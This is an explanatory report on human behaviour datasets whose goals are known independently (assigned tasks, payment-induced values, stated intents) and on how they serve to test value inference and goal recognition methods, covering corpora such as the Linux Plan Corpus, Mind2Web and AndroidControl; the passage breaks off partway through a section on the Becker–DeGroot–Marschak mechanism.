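# Human behavior datasets with known intentions for testing value inference

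## Why testing value inference needs behavior with known goals

Value inference means estimating what a person wants or cares about from their behavior, their words or both. Economists, for example, use car purchases to estimate how Danish households weigh price against other things, and then simulate the effect of a lower car tax. Robotics researchers use value inference so that a machine can learn a task by watching someone perform it. In AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in accordance with people's values, it is one proposed way to find out what those values are.

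A value inference method produces a claim about what someone wants, such as that a certain shopper wants to save money. Testing the method means comparing that claim with the ground truth, which is the correct answer. Ground truth is easy to get for a program that recognizes cats in photographs, because anyone can look at the photograph, but nobody can see what a shopper wanted by watching a recording of them shopping. The answer has to come from another source, and few datasets supply it.

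### One click, several explanations

A shopper on a website could put the cheapest kettle in the cart for different reasons, and the click would be identical in each case. The shopper may be saving money, may need a gift by that evening and have grabbed the first kettle on the page, or may not care which kettle they get.

This report gives separate meanings to five words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A *goal* is the outcome a person is trying to bring about in one stretch of activity, such as having a present in hand by seven o'clock. An *intention* is the person's commitment to pursue a goal, usually by some plan, such as sorting by price, taking the top item and paying for fast delivery. Goals and intentions both end when the activity does. A *value* is a lasting standard that guides many choices, so a thrifty shopper should also be thrifty when choosing a phone contract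 or a holiday. A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another. A thrifty shopper and a hurried one may both rank the same kettle above another for quite different reasons. A *reward* is a number that the researcher's model assigns to each situation or action, on the assumption that the person acts to collect as much reward as possible over time.

Research papers often don't distinguish between these. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the term "human values" notoriously imprecise and says the dominant approach defines values as preferences, sometimes called reward or utility. Under the definitions above, a method that infers a preference for the cheap kettle has not yet inferred that the buyer values thrift. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023) reserves the term "value inference" for inferring lasting standards, and splits the work into identifying which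 values matter in a context, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining the rankings of many people. A single purchase is weak evidence for a value because, as the paper warns, the ranking shifts with context. Someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic.

### How a method gets from actions to a goal

Goal recognition means picking the most likely goal from a known list, given the actions seen so far. Inverse reinforcement learning instead computes a reward function that would explain the observed behavior, without a list of candidate goals. It usually works from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person carrying out a task step by step. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in 2000. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, illustrates it with driving. Engineers would struggle to write down exactly how much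 more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, so they extract the weights from records of people driving. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and shows that economists had independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics, which they call dynamic discrete choice.

Much of this work rests on one formula, a form of Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

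The left side is the probability of a goal given what the person did. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so we get the probabilities by computing the right side for every candidate goal and then scaling the results to add up to one.

Suppose that half of all kettle buyers want to spend as little as possible, a fifth want a gift quickly and three tenths want any kettle at all. Savers choose the cheapest kettle 90% of the time, and the others choose it 60% of the time. Multiplying each group's share by its chance of choosing the cheapest kettle gives 0.45, 0.12 and 0.18, which scale to 0.60, 0.16 and 0.24. A click on the cheapest kettle therefore raises the probability that the buyer wants to save from 50% to 60%. Now suppose the shop sorts its page by price, so that hurried and indifferent buyers also choose the cheapest kettle 90% of the time. With only this assumption about how people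 shop changed, the probabilities stay at 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, and the click carries no information about the goal.

Each term on the right depends on assumptions about the person. The prior, P(goal), requires a complete list of candidate goals and an estimate of how common each one is. If the shopper is buying kettles to resell and resale is not on the list, that goal cannot be inferred, however many clicks are recorded. The likelihood, P(actions | goal), requires a model of how someone with that goal would behave, including how well they plan and what mistakes they make.

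The simplest model assumes a perfect planner, so a single step that would be wasteful for a goal rules that goal out. A less strict model, called Boltzmann or noisy rationality, makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is how good the action is for the person in the long run and σ sets the amount of noise. With σ near zero the person always takes the best action, and with a very large σ the choice is random. Rawat and Rust note that economics and inverse reinforcement learning interpret this formula differently. For economists, the shopper chooses perfectly but sees things the researcher doesn't, such as an ugly handle. In inverse reinforcement learning, the formula assumes that people like to vary their choices, and Rawat and Rust doubt that they do.

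Neither model covers a person who simply didn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents one that does. Its simulated planner searches for a plan up to a set limit, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. The paper treats these partial plans as the planner's intentions. In one puzzle, a character wants a blue gem behind locked doors, uses its first key to get closer, and gets stuck because it needed to collect two other keys first. The inference program still identifies the blue gem as the goal. Earlier methods that assumed every goal was achievable could not do this. The improvement came from a better assumption about the planner, so the method would fail if people plan in some other way.

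### Why a good forecast does not show that the goal was found

Large behavior logs rarely include people's goals, so researchers often score a method against what the person did next. *BehaviorMem* (2026), for example, builds its benchmark from browsing, clicks, favorites, cart additions and purchases on the Chinese shopping site Taobao between February 2023 and June 2026. It covers 1,194 users and 913,271 visits, arranged into 16,268 pairs of a history and the behavior that followed. The labels come automatically from the later behavior, so they are plentiful and objective, but they record only what a person did, such as buying a kettle, and not the reason for it.

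All three kettle shoppers will probably go to the checkout next. A program that has learned only that carts lead to checkouts will predict this as well as one that has correctly inferred who is buying a gift. Some later events would distinguish the two programs. If the kettle sells out, for example, the saver may wait for a discount while the gift buyer takes whatever ships today. But an ordinary log contains such an event only by chance, and a score averaged over thousands of routine steps will barely reflect it. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which tests predictions of decisions recorded on public blockchains, has this limit, and its documentation describes its labels as behavioral targets, "not as ground-truth psychological beliefs".

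How much this matters depends on the use. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that preferences inferred to imitate someone need not match the person's true intentions, as long as they help with the imitation. Rawat and Rust describe an example from Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A driver who gets a better route has little reason to mind if the model is wrong about why people avoid hills. But when the purpose is to understand what someone is after, Skalse and Abate argue, the match with true intentions is crucial. A forecasting score is then the wrong measure, because it doesn't test that match.

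### Why more behavior does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a large amount of data on behavior need not reveal the goal behind it. We could watch the shopper for years, in every kind of shop, and might still not know the goal.

The setup assumes an observer who knows the environment completely and also knows the person's policy π, the rule that fixes what the person does in every situation, so there is nothing left to predict. The observer only has to split the policy into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π. The first theorem is that for any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line, because a planner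 that ignores the reward function and always outputs π fits with every R.

The more memorable case involves two opposite explanations. Take a perfect planner p with reward R. Define a perverse planner −p, which does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Give the perverse planner the reward −R, and the two minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

In the kettle example, the first explanation is that the shopper wants to save money and chooses perfectly, and the second is that the shopper wants to waste money and always makes the worst choice for that goal. Under both explanations, the shopper buys the cheapest kettle every time. An assistant that believed the second would try to help by ordering the most expensive kettle in the shop.

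A milder and better-known ambiguity is that different reward functions explain the same optimal behavior. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal. Observing a rational person in enough different environments removes much of this ambiguity. It doesn't remove the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which comes from not knowing how rational the person is.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that an observer can't solve this problem by preferring the simpler explanation, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) adds only a few symbols. Other absurd explanations are also very short once the policy π is given, such as that the person wants nothing and mechanically follows π. They argue that the sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify which of our habits are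 biases and how strong each one is.

That last step is the weakest part of the paper, which presents it as a conjecture and describes the arguments for it as mostly qualitative. A sensible explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate complicated behavior. Inventing absurd rival explanations would also seem to threaten physics, where preferring simplicity works well enough. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but it is weaker against the reversed pair. When two explanations differ in length by only a few symbols, that small difference is a weak basis for deciding whether a person wants something or its opposite, and it depends on the programming language used to measure length.

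The clicks alone don't rule out the perverse shopper. People reject that explanation because they interpret each other's behavior using what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are shared beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Most readers will call that an error rather than a fondness for certain digits, but the payments alone are consistent with either explanation. The same ambiguity comes up constantly in ordinary behavior. For example, a shopper who pays extra for express delivery may value speed or may have misread the date.

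A method can supply such assumptions by fixing a model of the person in advance, but its conclusions then depend on that model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to act well. If the method assumes only that the learner's average shortfall approaches zero over time, it can recover the preferred action in each situation but not, in general, how the other actions rank. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can bound the error in the whole reward function. Yet Skalse and Abate hold that no realistic model of human behavior will be completely correct, and some errors have serious consequences.

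The other solution is to use a different kind of evidence. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that the kind of evidence matters more than the quantity. Two possible worlds could produce the same archive of a person's behavior even though the person would want different things done in each. Any procedure that reads only the archive must behave the same way in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most one, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. A longer archive from the same source doesn't change this. Reliable statements of preference, interventions, or a justified reason for excluding one of the worlds can distinguish the two.

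### What counts as a known goal

For most of its history, research on inverse reinforcement learning paid far more attention to algorithms than to the data they need. That has begun to change. In 2023, *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* called for strategies to build, maintain and evaluate datasets for value inference. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) went further and treated the whole problem as one of data. Its method drops the model of the person and trains a network on examples of behavior paired with known rewards, so that it learns to predict rewards directly from behavior. The labels rule out the perverse shopper because the training examples pair buying the cheap kettle with wanting to save.

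In a simulated task where a robot arm must pick up an object and place it somewhere, the network saw only gestures toward the target, with no picking or placing. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed about 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress. The network had learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 labeled states. But the rewards came from the simulator, and the researchers scripted the imperfect behavior. The guarantee they prove also holds only if new behavior comes from the same distribution as the training examples. Applying the approach to people requires human behavior with known goals, and Schwarzer and colleagues list only a handful of earlier studies that recorded people performing tasks with known rewards.

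A *verified* intention is one known from a source independent of the behavior. One test is whether the label could have been different had the actions been the same. It could not if the researcher computed the label from the actions. *Act2Intention* (2026) is a benchmark for inferring what phone users intend from their taps and swipes. Two of its three parts contain generated records. The third pairs real action records with personas, or user profiles, inferred from the same users' past behavior. Such a persona may be useful to a phone assistant, but it can't serve as an independent check on inferences from that behavior.

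Datasets of human behavior get their goals from four sources.

| Source | In the kettle example | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal: the researcher gives the participant a goal before recording begins | "Buy the cheapest kettle on this site." | Whether the participant pursued that goal or mainly wanted the session to end |
| Induced value: the researcher creates a preference by paying on a known schedule | The participant keeps whatever is left of a $50 budget. | Whether the money outweighed everything else the participant cared about |
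| Stated intent: the person who acted says what they were trying to do | "It's a present for my sister." | Whether the person knows and reports the real aim |
| Attributed intent: someone else judges what the intent was | A viewer of the recording writes "saving money". | Whether the viewer, who sees the same ambiguous click, guessed right |

Attributed intent meets the definition of "verified" only if the judge has information beyond the recording, such as from a conversation with the shopper. Otherwise the label is another inference from the same behavior, made by a human with human normative assumptions. Researchers usually defend such labels by their *reliability*, the degree to which different labelers agree, but a test needs *validity*, the degree to which the label matches what it is meant to measure. Ten viewers who all write "saving money" are perfectly reliable, but they are all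 wrong if the kettle was a present.

Stated intent can be as broad as "I'm shopping for a gift" or as narrow as a *rationale*, the person's written or spoken reason for one particular action ("I took this one because it ships today"). Because each rationale explains a single step, rationales are easier to compare with a method's step-by-step output. Assigned goals and payments give the researcher more control but reveal little about the participant's own values. Someone told to buy the cheapest kettle will do so whether or not they are thrifty at home, so a method that recovers the assigned goal has been tested on recognizing goals but not on inferring thrift.

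## Task logs and demonstrations in which the goal was assigned

The most direct way to know a person's goal is to assign it. The researcher gives a participant a task, records what the participant does and keeps the instruction as the label. The method being tested receives only the recording and has to infer the instruction.

Engineers building software to carry out commands on phones and websites have collected many recordings of people carrying out written commands. Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* that this material can also test goal inference if the input and output are swapped, so that a method receives the recording and has to infer the command. They rejected some collections because the instructions only told people which button to press or which field to fill in, without stating the goal.

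Anyone can download the four datasets below. The Monroe corpus contains no human behavior, but its makers tested the same program on it and on the Linux corpus, so it provides a useful comparison.

| Dataset | Size | Contents of each record | Access | Check on completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Plan Corpus | 547 sessions, 19 goal types | Typed commands and the assigned goal | University of Rochester website; free to use, with a request for citation | Participants declared whether they had succeeded |
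| Monroe Plan Corpus | 5,000 generated sessions, 10 goal types | A planning program's actions, full plan and goal | Same site and terms | The program produces only valid plans |
| Mind2Web | 2,350 demonstrations, 137 websites | Web pages, screenshots, actions and the instruction | Hugging Face; CC BY 4.0 licence | Annotators compared the steps with the instruction |
| AndroidControl | 15,283 demonstrations, 833 apps | Screenshots, lists of on-screen elements, actions and the instruction | Google Research's GitHub repository; Apache 2.0 licence | None |

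Both named licences allow reuse on light conditions such as giving credit, but copies of a dataset can differ. *Mem-W* (2026), which tests software agents on Mind2Web, used a version that includes the tasks but not the complete human action sequences needed to infer goals.

### The Linux Plan Corpus

Students, faculty and staff in the University of Rochester's computer science department produced the data for the *Linux Plan Corpus* in 2003. Each participant received a task in plain English and had to solve it by typing commands into the Linux operating system. They could use any command, with a few exceptions such as pipes, which chain commands together.

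Each of the 19 goal types is a template with blanks, such as "find a file named ___" or "move all files smaller than ___ bytes to the folder ___". A recognizer can therefore identify the goal type but fill in the blanks incorrectly. Successful sessions averaged 6.1 commands. The design followed a smaller Unix corpus that Neal Lesh had gathered from undergraduates at the University of Washington. Blaylock and Allen's *Statistical Goal Parameter Recognition* reports that Lesh's corpus has 59 successful sessions and 11 goals.

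In 2005, Blaylock and Allen, in *Recognizing Instantiated Goals using Statistical Methods*, described a recognizer that learns from such sessions by counting. To pick a goal type G after commands A₁ to Aₙ, it looks for the G that maximizes

P(G) × P(A₂ | A₁, G) × P(A₃ | A₂, G) × … × P(Aₙ | Aₙ₋₁, G)

The program again uses Bayes' rule, but it takes the likelihood from data instead of from a theory of how people plan. Each goal type's starting score is its frequency in the training sessions. At each new command, the program multiplies every goal's score by how often that command followed the previous one when people had that goal. It reports a goal only if the resulting probability passes a threshold, and otherwise outputs "don't know".

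One participant had to find a file with a certain name. The usual command for this is `find`, but the participant tried several times with `grep`, which searches for text inside files. For the rest of the session, the recognizer predicted that the participant was looking for text in a file. That was a sensible reading of the commands, and an observer who saw only the log might well have labeled the goal the same way, in which case the wrong prediction would have been counted as correct. We know it was wrong only because the researchers had assigned the goal.

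Blaylock and Allen had no automatic way to tell whether a participant had finished, so they asked the participant. Participants reported success in 457 of the 547 sessions, but in several of these they had apparently misunderstood the task and failed. Blaylock and Allen thought this was uncommon.

The two errors affect a test differently. The `grep` user had the assigned goal but didn't know how to reach it, so the label is right and a recognizer that misses the goal should lose a point. Someone who misread the task was pursuing a different goal, so the label is wrong and a recognizer that correctly identified that goal would lose a point. The overall score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

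Blaylock and Allen also left out the sessions that participants reported as failures. This simplifies training but removes some of the most interesting cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed their method to infer goals even from failed plans, so that a machine might help when a person's plan fails. The 90 sessions without a reported success would be well suited to testing this method on people.

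### Why the same recognizer did better on generated sessions

Human sessions are slow and expensive to collect, so Blaylock and Allen also made artificial ones. Their *Monroe Plan Corpus*, from the University of Rochester, is set in a disaster-response center, with goals such as repairing a power line, setting up a shelter or breaking up a riot. A program picks a goal and a starting situation at random. A planner, software that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, then produces a random valid plan. Generating all 5,000 sessions took less than ten minutes on a desktop computer.

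The recognizer's predictions of the goal type were correct 37.6% of the time on the Linux corpus and 95.6% of the time on the Monroe corpus. The corpora differ in too many other ways to attribute this gap of 58 percentage points to human messiness. Monroe supplied an average of 450 training sessions for each goal type, while the whole Linux corpus has about 24 for each. Monroe also has about half as many goal types to choose from.

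Linux is also a difficult domain because small additions to a command change what it does. For example, `ls` lists the files in a folder, but shows their sizes only with `-l`. Some of the Linux goals are also similar, such as finding a file by its name and finding one by its extension. When Blaylock and Allen let the recognizer predict two goals instead of one, the share of correct predictions on Linux rose to 64.1%, and they attribute much of the increase to these near-duplicates. That part of the error comes from the list of goals and would occur even if users typed every command correctly.

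Blaylock and Allen also tuned the confidence threshold separately for each corpus, choosing 0.4 for Linux and 0.7 for Monroe, so predictions on Monroe required a higher confidence score. This makes the Monroe figure look better but can't explain the gap. The recognizer also finished on the correct goal in 96.4% of Monroe sessions and 37.4% of Linux sessions, and the lower threshold should have helped Linux on that measure.

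The comparison therefore doesn't show how much human error lowers a score. To measure that, someone would have to run a planner on the 19 Linux goals, generate 457 sessions and train the same recognizer on them. The comparison does show that a high score on generated sessions doesn't reliably predict the score on human sessions. Generated data are still useful for finding faults in a recognizer, because a planner never misreads its task or pursues a different goal. The labels are therefore always correct, and wrong labels can't explain a recognizer's failures on Monroe.

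Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition*, tested goal recognition on recordings from the CMU-MMAC dataset of people cooking one of five recipes: brownies, eggs, a sandwich, salad or pizza. Some leading recognition methods are based on the assumption that people take the most efficient route to a goal, and score each goal by how much of a detour the observed actions would be. Earlier tests had used artificial settings and perfectly rational agents. Real cooks did things their recipe didn't strictly require, which made their goals hard for these methods to recognize. Adding a model trained on earlier recordings to learn which situations tend to go with each goal improved the results, especially early in a session.

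Wilken and colleagues wanted more recipes than the dataset had, so they generated sessions for five others. Their generator sometimes inserts a random action, with a probability that depends on the recipe, because an ordinary planner would have produced nearly the same efficient plan every time. This makes the output look more like a person cooking, but the inefficiency is based on the researchers' guess about how people are inefficient. A recognizer built on the same guess will do well on such data even if the guess is wrong.

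### Web and phone demonstrations

Newer datasets replace typed commands with recordings of screens. Mind2Web records people carrying out assigned tasks on popular websites, in 7.3 steps on average. AndroidControl does the same for phone apps, with an average of 5.5 steps. Android in the Wild, a larger phone dataset, has about 715,000 recordings but only about 30,000 distinct instructions. *Spatio-Temporal Token Pruning for Efficient High-Resolution GUI Agents* (2026) warns that this dataset's original split allows overlapping instructions in the training and test data. A method could then score well by remembering instructions it had already seen.

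Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, tried to recover the instruction from the recording with a language model small enough to run on a phone. The model first summarizes what was on the screen and what the person did at each step, using the steps just before and after it as context. Models tend to add guesses about the person's intentions, so the researchers had the model put those guesses in a separate field, which they discarded. Another copy of the model then reads all the summaries and writes one sentence stating the goal.

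The summaries used to train the second stage sometimes lacked details that appeared in the original instruction, so a model rewarded for reproducing the instruction learned to make details up. Cohen and colleagues edited each training label to remove details that the summaries didn't support, and the model then made up fewer details.

To score an answer, another model breaks both the true and the inferred instruction into separate facts. "Book a flight to Los Angeles on Friday" contains the task of booking a flight, the destination and the day. Precision is the share of inferred facts that are in the true instruction, and recall is the share of true facts that are in the inferred one. The F1 score combines the two and reaches 1 only if both are 1.

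| Method | Mind2Web F1 | AndroidControl F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B), prompted to reason through the whole recording | 0.659 | 0.594 |
| Same model, trained on whole recordings | 0.653 | 0.611 |
| Same model, two stages | 0.752 | 0.630 |
| Large model (Gemini 1.5 Pro), prompted to reason through the whole recording | 0.730 | 0.634 |

The first stage lost 16% of the true facts on Mind2Web, and the second lost 18% of those that remained. These models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The difference between the two columns will stay relevant longer, because much of it comes from the labels.

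### Details that no observer could recover

Some assigned goals cannot be inferred from the recording. Cohen and colleagues give an example from AndroidControl in which the participant is told to delete all emails from a certain sender, finds none in the inbox and stops. Berkovitch and colleagues had earlier found the same problem in a filtered part of Android in the Wild. When the task was to turn on the Wi-Fi and it was already on, observers concluded that the person wanted to see the Wi-Fi settings.

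Berkovitch and colleagues asked two people who didn't know the datasets to each describe the goal of 50 web recordings and 50 phone recordings. Two descriptions matched only if completing either task would also complete the other, so "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh" does not match "buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh". The observers' descriptions matched the assigned goal in 80% of the web cases and 76% of the phone cases. They matched each other in 81% of the web cases and 94% of the phone cases.

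On the phone recordings, the observers agreed closely with each other but matched the assigned goal noticeably less often. If the researchers had judged label quality by agreement between observers, they would have concluded that the labels were nearly perfect. Cohen and colleagues cite the 80% and 76% as the rates at which people agreed with each other, and suggest them as a practical upper limit for any method. The figures are actually rates of agreement with the assigned goal, which makes them better suited to that purpose, though they are not directly comparable with F1 scores.

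To test how much the AndroidControl labels contributed to the lower scores, Cohen and colleagues had a model clean them, then checked 100 by hand and still changed about 30%. When measured against statements that experts wrote for 100 recordings, the two-stage method's F1 score rose from 0.596 to 0.701, and the large model's rose from 0.635 to 0.724, close to its score on Mind2Web. They conclude that noisy labels account for most of the difference between the two datasets.

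That conclusion is reasonable if the question is how well a model reads a recording, but less convincing if the question is what the person wanted. In the email example, the participant was trying to delete emails, so the "noisy" label is the true one. An expert who watches the recording and writes "look for emails from this sender" has replaced the assigned goal with an attributed intent, which is easier to match because it contains only what an observer can see. Reporting both scores would be better, since the difference between them roughly indicates how much of the goal was not visible in the behavior. For AndroidControl, this estimate can only be rough because nobody checked whether participants did what they were told, so some of the unmatched details may belong to tasks that the participant misread or abandoned.

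Mind2Web avoids that uncertainty because annotators confirmed that the steps matched the instruction, but this limits the dataset to goals that a recording can reveal. Berkovitch and colleagues went further and assumed that every recording achieves its goal. These tests cover only the easier cases, so the scores don't measure how well a method infers the goals of people who fail, give up or find that there was nothing to do.

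The cleaning also removed stated reasons, which can matter for inferring values. AndroidControl's instructions imitate real requests, and one asks for a particular aria because the speaker is tired of the bustle of the world and wants a peaceful mind. The cleaning step reduced this to the app and the song. A wish for peace is closer to a value than a wish to hear Maria Callas, but here it was part of a script. The person tapping the screen may have felt calm already or disliked opera, so a method that inferred a love of tranquility from the recording would have learned nothing true about that person.

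*AndroidControl-Curated* (2025) describes further faults: instructions too vague to follow, steps where several actions would have worked but the benchmark accepted only one, and labels that contradict what was on the screen. It rewrote or corrected these, so researchers comparing new results with older ones need to state which edition they used.

In June 2026, *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* tested a method on Mind2Web that needs no training on the dataset. A language model first turns the logged actions for each of 2,022 tasks into a detailed description, then infers the overall task from it. One test checks whether the inferred description can be used to pick out the correct instruction from a list of either all the tasks or only those on the same website. The same-website list is a useful control because knowing that someone was on an airline's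 website rules out most of the full list but doesn't help distinguish one flight booking from another.

Some new datasets look almost identical to these, but their labels were written after the actions. For *M²-Miner* (2026), software agents explore phone apps, and a language model then writes an intent to fit some of the paths they took. For the *T2T Technical Report* (2026), a model watches tutorial videos and writes an instruction for each task it sees. These labels are not independent of the actions, though the data may still be good for training software to use a phone.

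### People who know exactly where they are going

Navigation games on a grid leave almost no room to argue over what an instruction means, whereas even short web tasks leave some. For *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) recruited 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker played 15 games on a six-by-six grid, moving up, down, left or right around blocked squares to a designated goal. A game ended when the player reached the goal, so completion needed no separate check.

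The researchers then predicted individual moves by players whose data they had set aside. A model that always takes the shortest path was right 71% of the time. A neural network trained on the moves of 160 other players was right 84% of the time. The players had one simple goal and could see the whole board, but they still departed from the shortest path often enough for the network to learn the pattern.

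Some of the remaining 29% may reflect equally short routes rather than detours, since an open grid often has several shortest routes between two squares. A model that predicts only one of them will be wrong when a player takes another. The network may do better partly because it learned which of the tied routes people tend to take. Either way, a goal recognizer that treats every departure from its predicted path as evidence of a different goal will make mistakes, even in a setting this simple.

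In a second experiment, another 200 workers each played on 30 boards. On every board, the researchers randomly assigned one of two possible goals, and a program guessed which one from the first part of the player's route. Because the researchers knew the goals, they could check the guesses. They had redesigned some of the boards so that routes to the two goals would separate early. The guesses were most accurate on boards redesigned with the model of movement learned from the human data, and less accurate on boards redesigned for players who always take the shortest path.

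### Whether people adopt the goals they are given

All these datasets rely on the assumption that people adopt the goals they are given. This can fail when participants misread the task, as happened in the Linux corpus, when they understand it but don't much care about it, or when they add aims of their own. Someone paid to pretend to buy a kettle may also want to finish quickly, look competent or avoid typing in an address. The recording then reflects several goals, but the label includes only one. Paying participants based on performance gives them a reason of their own to pursue the assigned goal, but it doesn't remove their other aims.

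Russell and Grimes measured how assigned searches differ from self-chosen ones in *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks*. In the fall of 2005, Google paid 401 people to search the Web on their own computers over two weeks. The participants did not know that Google was behind the study. Four of each person's five tasks were assigned, such as finding the address of the nearest branch of a supermarket. For the fifth, participants searched for something that interested them. The researchers later dropped the assigned news searches because people who switched to a specialized news site behaved too differently from everyone else.

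| Average per session | Self-chosen task | Assigned task |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 287 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Different queries | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| Uses of the back button | 3.08 | 1.5 |

People spent almost twice as long on their own tasks as on assigned ones but typed fewer different queries. They kept returning to the same results page and trying other links. Russell and Grimes concluded from the logs that people were more engaged when the question was their own. Someone with no interest in the answer may accept the first plausible one.

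Whether a goal was assigned matters for any method that learns how people with a given goal behave. If it learns from assigned searches that people stop at the first adequate result, it may infer that a shopper carefully comparing leather jackets can't find what they want. The likelihood in Bayes' rule would be accurate for paid participants but wrong for shoppers.

Engagement may not be the whole explanation, because the assigned tasks were also far more specific. One was to find a man's watch as a gift for under $200, while a typical self-chosen task was "find a leather jacket". A precise task gives people words to type and makes it obvious when to stop. Russell and Grimes acknowledge this, and suggest that people doing their own searches may work out what would satisfy them as they go. In that case the goal changes during the session, and a single label written at the start can't describe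 it. Cohen and colleagues say their datasets lack both shifting goals like these and tasks that span several apps. *FC-MIR* (2025), which infers intent from phone screens, also notes that existing recordings mostly show one task carried through to the end, while real use includes many redundant steps.

The main reason to assign goals is that researchers can do it at random. In the second grid experiment, players were randomly assigned one of two goals. The two groups were alike on average, so any systematic difference in their routes came from the goal. The prior was also known exactly, at one half for each goal. Self-chosen goals offer neither advantage. People who search for leather jackets may be younger, richer or better at searching than people who look up a supermarket, so a program could appear to recognize the goal when it had only learned to recognize the type of person. It would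 then fail on people whose goal was unusual for their type, such as a skilled searcher looking up a supermarket.

Russell and Grimes recommend using assigned tasks to test particular features of a search engine and self-chosen tasks to learn how people behave over a whole session. A useful variation for goal inference would be to have one participant choose a task and write it down, then assign it to someone else in the same words. Any difference between the two recordings could then not come from the wording. With enough pairs, the average difference would show how much it matters that the goal was the person's own.

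## Games and experiments in which payment sets the goal

Telling participants to buy the cheapest kettle doesn't make them care what it costs, so experimental economists use payment to give participants a goal. They hand out objects with no use outside the laboratory, such as cards or tokens, and promise to buy each one back for a stated sum. A token that the researcher will redeem for $5 is worth $5 to anyone who wants money, so the researcher knows the participant's preference before the participant makes any choices.

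In *Experimental economics*, Vernon Smith (1976) used the term "induced value" for setting participants' goals through payment. He wanted to test theories about markets, which requires buyers and sellers whose valuations the researcher already knows. Testing value inference also requires participants whose values are known in advance.

### From a payment schedule to a known preference

Suppose a researcher will pay a buyer $5.00 for a first token, $3.50 for a second and $1.50 for a third. Tokens cost $2.50 each in the experiment's market.

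| Tokens bought | Researcher pays | Buyer spends | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $5.00 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 2 | $8.50 | $5.00 | $3.50 |
| 3 | $10.00 | $7.50 | $2.50 |

A participant who wants to earn the most money should buy two tokens, or three if the price drops to $1 and one if it rises to $4. An assigned goal identifies only what the participant was trying to achieve, but this payment schedule ranks every possible outcome. Researchers can therefore use it to test methods that infer a whole reward function as well as methods that pick a goal from a list.

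The researcher doesn't need to know how much the buyer likes money. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, writes the buyer's satisfaction as U(R(q) − pq), where q is the number of tokens, R(q) is what the researcher pays for them, p is the price, and U is the buyer's unknown taste for money. As long as U always rises with money, the number of tokens that makes R(q) − pq largest also makes U largest. A student who is short of cash and a professor who barely notices a few dollars should both buy two tokens.

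Payment sets the goal only under certain conditions, which Healy describes in lecture notes on Smith's work (*ExpEcon Methods*). People must always want more of the reward (*nonsatiation*). The reward must depend on their choices in a way they know and understand (*saliency*), so a fee for showing up doesn't count. It must also outweigh their other motives, including the wish to avoid effort (*dominance*). Participants should see only their own payoffs (*privacy*), so that envy, generosity and the desire to come first don't affect their decisions. Smith's list also includes *parallelism*, the assumption that results carry over outside the laboratory, but a label for the participants' goal can be correct without it.

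Dominance is the hardest condition to check. In the token example, the second token adds only $1.00 to what the buyer keeps. A buyer who finds trading so tiresome that each purchase feels like losing $1.20 will stop at one. A method that infers values from this buyer's choices may conclude that a second token isn't worth $2.50 to them. That conclusion would be right once the effort of trading is counted, but wrong according to the payment schedule. Smith acknowledged that the researcher sets only the gross value and never observes the effort of thinking and acting. The usual remedy was a small commission on each trade, five cents in two of the market experiments Smith describes.

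Privacy makes the label more accurate by removing social motives, but many people would like to infer those motives. Healy asks students to discuss whether researchers should want to rule them out. There is a good case for doing so when testing market theory, but in a study of whether someone is generous, privacy removes the motive the study is meant to measure.

### Why $2 is the best price for a $2 card

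In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) used an induced value to check the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. This mechanism, proposed in 1964, is a standard tool economists use to find out what an object is worth to someone.

Each student received a card that the experimenter would redeem for exactly $2. The student wrote down a selling price and then uncovered a posted price, drawn at random between zero and an upper limit that ranged from $4 to $8. If the posted price was higher than the student's price, the student sold the card at the posted price. Otherwise the student kept the card and redeemed it for $2.

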